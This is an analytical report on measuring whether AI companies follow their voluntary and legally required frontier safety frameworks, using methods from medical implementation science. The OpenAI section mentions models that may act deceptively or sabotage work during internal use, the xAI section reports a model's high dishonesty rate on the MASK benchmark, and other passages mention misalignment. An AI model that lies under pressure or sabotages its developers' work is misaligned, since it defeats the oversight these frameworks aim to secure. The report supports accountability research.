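# Measuring adoption fidelity and effect of voluntary AI safety frameworks

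## Safety frameworks and the study of how guidelines are put into practice

A safety framework is a policy in which a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The company typically names the dangers it will test for, the test results that would call for action, the safeguards it would then put in place, and the circumstances in which it would hold a model back. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025, eleven other companies had followed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules that center on such documents.

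A company could publish a safety framework without acting on it, or follow it fully without making anyone safer. Medicine has long faced both problems. Expert bodies publish guidelines, but many clinicians do not change their practice, and a research field has developed to measure who follows a guideline, how closely, and with what result for patients. Much, but not all, of that field's method also applies to AI companies.

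### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer runs evaluations (tests of what the model can do) to see how close a model is to the threshold, and promises particular safeguards if the model reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls these promises "if-then commitments".

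OpenAI's framework has two such levels. If a model reaches "High" capability in a risk area, OpenAI promises strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

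The risks that developers cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. They differ on which other risks to include. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Cohere concentrates on more everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The developers' promises also differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve documents and gives the following counts.

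| Element | Developers that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outside party | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
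| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Four of the twelve developers (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) give no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The last row matters because a developer that tests a model without the right tools or prompts can underestimate its capabilities, and a threshold is of little use if the test cannot detect that the model has passed it.

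METR's counts record only whether a framework includes an element, and one sentence can be enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve documents on 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Governance was often weak, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and their criteria are demanding. They also scored only what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than their documents describe.

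### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first attempt at one. Governments provided the larger push. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further signatories by February 2025, and METR puts the final number at twenty.

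Twelve of those twenty signatories had kept their promise to publish by December 2025, according to METR's count. METR's tracking page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but didn't publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these eight may have published since, so twelve is best read as a minimum.

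Developers also keep revising their published frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Much of the commentary on that policy, including the comparisons above, concerns version 2.2 or earlier.

### What is still voluntary

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and people still commonly describe them that way. For the largest developers this is now only partly true.

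California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. They must review it at least once a year, publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, and make no materially false or misleading statement about whether they comply.

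The law leaves the contents of the framework to the company. It lists ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company, and requires the developer to describe its own approach to each. It sets no threshold and prescribes no test, and none of the ten topics is a condition for halting a model. A developer whose framework promises little can therefore comply without doing much. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements, welcomed this flexibility. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this arrangement as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. It is uncertain how far verification can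 go. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

New York and Illinois have largely copied California's wording. The law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), covers the amended RAISE Act, under which a new state office will monitor compliance and can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law goes further in one respect, as large developers will have to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year.

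The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show that they meet them. A provider that does not sign must prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta is not listed as a signatory, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code requires more detail than the American laws do. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories still propose the level of risk they will accept, but they must justify it, estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier, and log how and why they change their framework.

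| Rule | Framework duty begins | Whom it covers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Fines; no compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | State oversight office; no compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, with the AI Act's duties | Signatories with the most advanced models | European Commission |

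According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information or recall a model were due to start in August 2026, a year after the duties themselves.

California requires large developers to have a safety framework and, at least formally, to follow it, but they still decide nearly everything that determines how demanding it is. In the United States, frameworks remain entirely voluntary for smaller companies and for those whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the models are.

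### Why medicine began to study uptake

Doctors noticed long ago that medical practice does not always follow what is known to work. Wilson and Kislov, in *Implementation Science*, trace this concern to Florence Nightingale's inquiries into surgical outcomes. In the 1930s a British doctor, Glover, found that tonsillectomy rates varied widely across England and Wales, and concluded that surgeons often operated without adequate cause.

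The modern field grew out of disappointment with clinical guidelines. From the late 1980s, health agencies put great effort into gathering research evidence and turning it into guidelines, hoping that clinicians would read them and change their practice. In Canada, Lomas and colleagues recognised that guidelines alone were unlikely to change practice, and groups in the United States and Europe began to study what would. The field got its name in 2006 from the journal *Implementation Science*. Its practitioners study how to get proven treatments into routine use, and they measure things that would be background in a drug trial: whether clinics take up a practice, whether staff deliver it as designed, how far it spreads, and whether it lasts.

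### Adopted, followed, how widely, and did it help

It is easy to run these questions together, and a good deal of public argument about frameworks does so. They need different evidence.

*Adoption* is the decision to start using something. In the 1950s, the sociologist James Coleman and colleagues interviewed doctors in Illinois 15 months after a new antibiotic, tetracycline, came on the market, and found that a doctor's ties to other doctors were strongly associated with using it. For AI companies, adoption means signing the Seoul commitments or publishing a safety framework. It is the easiest of the four to count because companies announce it.

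*Fidelity* is the degree to which people carry out a programme as written. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) describes a residential treatment programme for adolescents with substance-abuse problems. Staff logged the hours of service they provided, and evaluators found from the logs that the adolescents were getting about half the hours the programme prescribed. If a developer promised to test every major model for help with biological weapons before release, an AI researcher would similarly ask whether it tested each one, in the way it had described, before the release date.

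*Reach* is how widely a programme applies. A hospital might deliver an exercise programme for hip-fracture patients perfectly, but only to the one in ten who see a particular physiotherapist. Similarly, a developer might apply its framework carefully to public releases while its own staff work for months with a more capable model that nobody has assessed. California's law includes internal use among its ten topics for this sort of reason. Reach can also describe how widely frameworks apply across the industry. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no framework for severe risks that anyone could apply.

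The last of the four, *effect*, is the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues cite two studies of programmes that help people with mental health problems find work, in which participants did worst where staff had implemented the programme poorly. For a safety framework, the corresponding question might be whether fewer people got effective help with a cyberattack than would have if the developer had never written one. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the framework, so effect is much the hardest of the four to establish. Even the employment studies show only an association, since well-run services may implement programmes better and also get better results for other reasons.

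A favourable answer to one question is little evidence about the others. But a researcher cannot interpret an effect without knowing the fidelity. If a programme seems to achieve nothing, either it doesn't work or nobody carried it out properly. Judging a programme ineffective when it was never properly carried out is a *Type III error*.

Partial adoption can make an effective safeguard look ineffective. Suppose a safeguard would halve successful misuse of any model it protects. A developer has five models with equal amounts of successful misuse. It promises the safeguard for all five but installs it on only one, so total successful misuse falls by a tenth (half of one fifth). An outsider who knew about the promise but saw only the total would conclude that the safeguard barely works, and might recommend dropping it when the sensible remedy would be to install it on the other four models.

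Interpreting a serious incident at a company with a framework requires the same care. The incident counts against the framework's *adequacy*, meaning whether following it would keep risk acceptably low, if the company followed it fully, but is evidence about the company if it ignored its own rules. Critics who cite an incident as proof that frameworks do not work, without checking whether the company followed its framework, risk a Type III error. Defenders may similarly be tempted to credit a framework for a year without serious incidents, when the company may not have applied it.

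### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Clinical guidelines usually rest on trials, so implementation researchers can largely assume that following a guideline benefits patients and focus on getting clinics to follow it. Wilson and Kislov describe the field as concerned with evidence-based interventions. Nobody has run a trial of a safety framework. Individual parts may have some evidence behind them, such as tests of how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, but whether the whole framework reduces severe harm is an open question. A high fidelity score for an AI company is therefore not evidence of safety in the way that a high score for a stroke unit might be.

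Clinics often adapt a programme to local conditions. Carroll and colleagues accept this as long as staff keep the programme's essential components, which researchers can identify by comparing results across many studies of it. Where those components are unknown, they argue, staff need to follow the whole programme. The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks, because nobody yet knows which promises a developer could skip without making the framework less effective.

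Perhaps the bigger difference is who writes the rules. AI developers write the rules they will follow and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient, whereas a body such as Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence writes guidelines for clinicians it does not employ. Carroll and colleagues report a study in which general practitioners were, by their own account, nearly twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. In safety frameworks, vagueness may instead raise apparent fidelity, because no outsider can show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A scoring method that ignored this vagueness would give the highest scores to the companies that committed to least.

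A national guideline may apply in thousands of hospitals and surgeries, so researchers can compare places that followed it with places that did not, and chance differences tend to average out. There are only about a dozen safety frameworks, all different, and each is carried out by a single company. The number of companies is unlikely to grow much soon. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the relevant duties. Statistical methods that work well for hospitals will often have too few cases here, so researchers will have to rely more on detailed studies of individual companies.

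The four questions and the warning about Type III errors still apply to AI, since neither depends on who wrote the programme or how many sites use it. But because of these differences, researchers have to establish fidelity and effect separately for AI, whereas in medicine they can often infer much of the effect from fidelity.

There is little evidence so far on how faithfully companies follow their safety frameworks or what effect the frameworks have. Bengio and colleagues judge the frameworks' effectiveness to be uncertain and say it depends on how well, and to what extent, companies implement them. They found outside assessments of compliance to be limited because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little of the relevant information, and no standardised external audit exists. The nearest precedent they cite is a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found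 that companies had fulfilled some measures much better than others. In February 2026, they considered it too early to assess the new laws' effect on company practice or on actual harm. California's law had then been in force for a month, and the first audits under the Illinois law are still more than a year away.

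## Turning a framework into items that can be checked

Developers write safety frameworks as prose, and a single paragraph can mix firm promises with aims, background and things the company might do. Before anyone can judge how faithfully a company followed its framework, someone has to turn the text into items, each a single commitment worded so that a scorer can decide whether the company kept it. This takes judgment, because people can read the same commitment differently. Two prominent disputes over whether a company broke its framework, at xAI and OpenAI, were largely about how to read a single commitment.

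### The procedure

1. Extract every commitment. Copy out each sentence in which the company states what it does, will do or may do, including footnotes and closing sections. An exception can sit pages away from the rule it qualifies.

2. Split compound commitments. One sentence of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject safety recommendations, and gives a board committee oversight of those decisions. That makes two items, since the leadership could do its part while the committee did nothing.

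3. Record five things for each item: the actor who must do it, the trigger that makes it fall due, the action, the deadline, and the evidence that would be sufficient to show that the company did it. Decide on the evidence before looking at the company's conduct. Otherwise it is easy to accept whatever the company happens to have published.

4. Leave gaps as gaps. If the company gave no deadline, write "none stated" and don't supply a reasonable one. A scorer who turns "may consult outside experts" into "consults outside experts" has invented a promise.

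5. Mark the undecidable items and give the reason. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) lists benchmark results among the information it "may publish", so the company keeps to its word whether it publishes them or not. Other items are clearly worded but depend on records that only the company holds. A reviewer with inside access could settle those, whereas no amount of access would settle a "may".

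6. Have a second person repeat the extraction from the original text, without seeing the first list. The two then compare lists, discuss the differences, and record any that remain.

Undecidable items should stay on the list. If a researcher drops them, a framework with three firm promises and forty vague ones looks the same as one with only three firm promises.

The usual measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

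$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they sort 100 sentences into commitments and other text. Each labels 70 as commitments, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only moderate despite the 80% agreement. They should then tighten their rules for what counts as a commitment and try again on a fresh passage.

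There is no correct number of items. One study of the commitments AI companies made to the White House used 30 indicators, and a longer framework could produce more. But splitting a passage into more items gives it more weight in a simple average, so the same splitting rule should apply throughout the document.

### Text, controls or maturity levels

In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three options for how far the items in such a review should depart from the developer's own words.

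A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. This takes little effort, and outsiders can easily understand the results because each grade corresponds to a sentence they can look up. However, two reviewers may reasonably interpret the same sentence differently.

Another option is to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that are either present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give mock controls for the objective of keeping a safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. These include two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and records whether each one is present.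 Finance and technology companies already work this way, so standards and experienced reviewers exist, and the company can see what to fix when a control fails. But controls take more resources to draw up, and rigid ones may stop a company from responding to a new risk.

Reviewers can also grade processes by maturity. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds, reviewers might grade its forecasting on five levels. At the lowest, the company does little or no forecasting. At the third, it forecasts consistently, using a fully described process, and managers use the results. At the fifth, its forecasts match those of the best human forecasters. The company passes if it reaches a target level, often the third. Grades suit processes that are too complicated for a yes-or-no judgment, and they show which part needs work. However, they are expensive to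 set up, reviewers rarely use them to assess compliance, and they can draw attention away from problems that need a single fix.

Homewood and colleagues suggest using the plain text for a minimalist review and controls for more ambitious ones. None of their suggested packages includes maturity levels. Leaving them out seems right for measuring fidelity, since a developer can have a mature process without keeping its commitments.

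Controls have a drawback that matters more for research than for management. The company, or a firm it pays, would normally write them, and might start from controls it already has. A perfect score would then show that the company does what its controls describe, which may be less than its framework promises. An outside researcher also can't see whether a meeting took place. The itemising procedure above is a compromise. It stays close to the published wording, as a plain-text review does, but fixes the trigger and the evidence in advance, as a control would. A reviewer with inside access can add controls under each item, provided that somebody other than the company checks that they cover the original promise.

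### xAI's limit on dishonesty

MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. In its August 2025 framework, xAI made a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK its criterion for "system deployment". This looks like an ideal item because it includes a number, a named test and a clear point at which the criterion applies.

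Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. xAI reasoned that the result did not pose serious concerns because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant.

Critics saw the case as a clear breach. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and lists the case under "Ignoring the rules". She adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

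The documents mostly support the critics. The August framework contains no exemption for coding models. In the model card, xAI acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat and said it ran the usual safety tests for that reason. It ran MASK through its ordinary programming interface, without the software that turns the model into a coding agent, so the 71.9% applies to one of the ways customers could use the model.

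The best support for xAI is a passage near the end of the framework, where the company says the expected benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A scorer who extracted only the sentence with the number would miss this exception. But xAI's example is the release of a hacking-capable model to trusted defenders, and xAI did not claim in the model card to have weighed benefits against risks. xAI (2025) reissued the framework in December with the same limit and still no coding exemption, though xAI (2026) had dropped the number by June 2026.

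Wording the item to cover "every model that customers can use, by any route" could have prevented most of this argument, but it would have done little to show whether the limit was a good one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, xAI could have kept this item perfectly and gained very little safety.

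### OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment

In OpenAI's case, the dispute was about the condition that triggers a safeguard. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes extensive safeguards against misuse by criminals and other outsiders. The disputed safeguard was a different one, meant to protect against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work while OpenAI's own staff used it on a large scale.

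According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require this protection and that OpenAI had not put it in place. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

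The critics have the stronger case on the wording. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High rating alone was sufficient, and it promised to make its intended meaning more explicit. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the requirement looked clear to him, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. None of this disproves OpenAI's account of what it intended, but a scorer has to work from what a company published.

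Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the scorer still needs to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The system card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model before release, saw it continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't establish long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but it makes it hard to conclude confidently that the model lacked it.

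OpenAI also handled the two parts of its trigger differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy it took a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had taken a precautionary approach to both, the item would have applied even on OpenAI's own reading.

OpenAI says it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal report on safeguards against internal risks. On the critics' reading, then, OpenAI apparently did not keep the commitment. On OpenAI's reading, nobody can tell whether the commitment applied, so accepting that reading changes the score from "not kept" to "undecidable", not to "kept".

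The records for the two items might look like this.

| Field | xAI: limit on dishonesty | OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | xAI | OpenAI |
| Trigger | Deployment of a model | Critics: High in cybersecurity. OpenAI: High in cybersecurity plus long-range autonomy |
| Action | Keep the MASK dishonesty rate below 50% | Protect large-scale internal use against a misaligned model |
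| Deadline | Before deployment (implied) | Before large-scale internal use (implied) |
| Sufficient evidence | Score in the model card | Account of safeguards adequate for internal risks |
| Score | Not kept, unless the exception for benefits applies | Critics' trigger: apparently not kept. OpenAI's trigger: undecidable |

When an item has two tenable readings, the simplest remedy is to score it under each and publish both results. A company's clarification deserves less weight if it is issued alongside the release it excuses than if it was issued earlier. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before releasing the model. The disagreement continued after that release, and in July 2026 experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the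 company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

### Vague wording

Medicine offers some evidence that wording affects conduct as well as measurement. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) examined 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch general practitioners, covering 47 recommendations from ten national guidelines. The doctors followed clear recommendations in 67% of decisions and vague ones in 36%, the near-doubling that Carroll and colleagues cite. They also followed uncontroversial recommendations more often than controversial ones, in 68% of decisions compared with 35%.

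These figures come from forms the doctors filled in about their own conduct after each consultation. A trained observer checked four of the doctors and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.76), but four is a small sample, and all 61 had been chosen partly for their interest in the project. The study was also observational, and Grol and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from it. Clarity, controversy and the need to change routines together explained only 17% of the variation in whether doctors followed a recommendation.

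Four experienced doctors who knew the guidelines well independently judged whether each recommendation had attributes such as vagueness, and their agreement was limited (average kappa 0.46). This is a good reason for anyone itemising a safety framework to take the second extraction seriously.

The most detailed study of the wording of AI companies' frameworks is a 65-criteria assessment by SaferAI, a research organisation. In the latest version, from March 2026, Stelling and colleagues divide the criteria among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with a lower score for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers each did the initial scoring for different areas, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and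 reasoning behind all 780 scores for the twelve frameworks, so others can check them. SaferAI helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

A company that adopted the best provision any company has for each criterion would score 51%, against a median of 18%. This "peer ceiling" is 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment and 28% for risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do and to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

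The scores cover only the frameworks' text, so a careless company can outscore a careful one by writing a more detailed framework. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it kept a third of its promises. Leaving out other evidence can also reverse a ranking. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts other evidence of safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. For measuring fidelity, the study is useful as a guide to how much of each framework a scorer will be able to check.

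One argument for flexible wording is that the technology changes quickly, so a precise promise can become pointless or even harmful within months. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic when so much is technically uncertain. Gallagher reports a related argument by the policy writer Dean Ball, that California's law may be stronger for not prescribing standards, since lawmakers cannot keep up. Firm triggers can also move the pressure from the wording of a rule to the test that triggers it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a positive finding could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

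Ball's argument is stronger for laws than for company policies. A legislature may need years to correct a bad rule, but a developer can revise its own framework whenever it likes, so it has less need to write "as appropriate". Companies can also keep much of the flexibility they want while writing items that can be checked. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it "may" seek outside expert advice before final decisions, and could instead have named the conditions under which it would. Google DeepMind expected its security measures to change substantially, and could have said which sources it would consult, how it would choose new measures and who would be responsible. Both changes would leave the technical decision open but let a reviewer check that it was made in the way the company promised.

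Some triggers will probably still require judgment. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and at first said that the existing evaluations applied. Most people would call that increase material, but the text contains no numerical threshold. A researcher can set a threshold in advance, apply it to every company with a similar clause, and label it as the researcher's own.

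### Which items are essential

When a list is long, researchers need to identify which components are essential, meaning that the programme would not have its intended effect without them. They can ask the programme's designers, but Carroll and colleagues prefer to compare results across studies, a method known as component analysis. If patients do well wherever clinics deliver the exercises, and equally well with or without the leaflets, the leaflets are probably dispensable.

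Component analysis can't yet be used on safety frameworks. It needs a measured outcome and many sites that carry out the same programme to different degrees, and no two AI companies share a framework. A framework's designers may be able to say which promises they consider central. But they work for the company under review, or used to, so they have some reason to call whatever the company already does essential. It helps to ask them before anyone gathers evidence of the company's conduct, and to ask people outside the company the same question.

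Dependencies between commitments can help identify which items are core. If a developer never runs the test for a dangerous capability, the safeguard tied to that test never falls due, and a scorer might record no breach. Under OpenAI's own reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex clause, its lack of a robust autonomy test had this effect. Tests, their thresholds, and the duty to act on the results are therefore reasonable candidates for a provisional core. The rest of the framework needs them to operate, but that doesn't show that they reduce harm or that items outside the core are useless.

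Until somebody identifies the essential components, a scorer has to score every item on the list, including those about record-keeping and staff training. A researcher who has a provisional set of essential items can mark them in a separate column and report their results alongside those for the full list. A company should not be allowed to drop an item as inessential merely because it failed to carry it out.

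## Choosing which version of a framework to score against

Developers revise their frameworks, so a list of items to score applies to only one version. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that it had finished its latest round of model tests three days after the three-month limit. It published the review together with version 2.0 of the policy, which extended the limit to six months. A researcher scoring that round would record a missed deadline under version 1.0 but not under version 2.0.

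Three days are trivial, but the same thing can happen with any commitment. A developer that writes its own rules can reach perfect fidelity by deleting the promises it doesn't keep. Anyone who scores a framework therefore has to choose a baseline, the version of the text the items are taken from, and report it with the score.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the version in force on the day the commitment fell due. Scoring against it shows whether the company did what it was promising at the time, so it is the right choice for judging an accusation of breach. That day is the day of the trigger, such as a model's release, not the day the researcher opens the company's website. It is safest to save a dated copy of every version.

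Scoring against a frozen earlier version shows whether the company has kept the promises that were in place when other people decided to rely on them. A researcher might freeze the text that applied when the company signed the Seoul commitments, or when legislators chose to let companies write their own frameworks. The company can't raise this score by rewriting its framework. However, this method penalises a company for dropping a rule that turned out to be useless, and gives no credit for promises it added later.

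A common core is a list of commitments that several developers share, fixed at some date. It allows a fair comparison between companies, and no company can change it by editing its own document. But it may contain very little. Only three of the nine elements in METR's comparison appeared in all twelve frameworks, and a researcher who wants the core to include conditions for halting development has to leave out four of the companies.

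Suppose a company publishes ten commitments. Two years later it deletes four and stops following them, but carries out the other six in full. Five of the original ten, including one of the deleted four, also appeared in its competitors' frameworks.

| Baseline | Items | Carried out | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in force | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Original version | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Common core | 5 | 4 | 80% |

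All three figures are correct, but the 100% would mislead a reader who remembered the original ten promises, and the 60% would mislead a reader who assumed it measured compliance with the company's current rules.

A company can also delete a promise and continue the practice. If it went on doing two of the four deleted things, it would score 80% against the original, because a frozen baseline measures conduct, not wording. If it instead stopped all four, then added four new promises and kept them, it would score 100% against the current text but still 60% against the original. It makes sense to report both scores, along with the number of items the company dropped, added and reworded.

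### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for Anthropic because it has revised its framework often. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant to stop attackers with fairly modest resources from misusing a model to make chemical or biological weapons, or from stealing its weights. Anthropic described this level in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

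The promise always had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic’s thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, so anyone scoring against version 2.2 needs to extract it along with the promise it qualifies.

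The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company had loosened smaller rules well before 2026. In version 2.0, it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far from a threshold. It also dropped the required sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the threshold, saying that the science could not support such a precise figure. In version 2.1, it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Additions in the same versions included a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

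Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training or release, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Theft of weights by states | Anthropic to meet a higher security standard at later thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry; Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 |
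| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written case on misalignment risk at the lower one | One threshold, at about the higher level; no written case promised |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering overall risk and some internal models |
| Future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments |

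Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but it reversed the default for future ones. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. Under the new one, it starts from a lower standard and raises it only if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

These competitor clauses are difficult to score. If there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. It also promises a delay if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Outsiders will know even less, so for now most of these items should be scored as undecidable.

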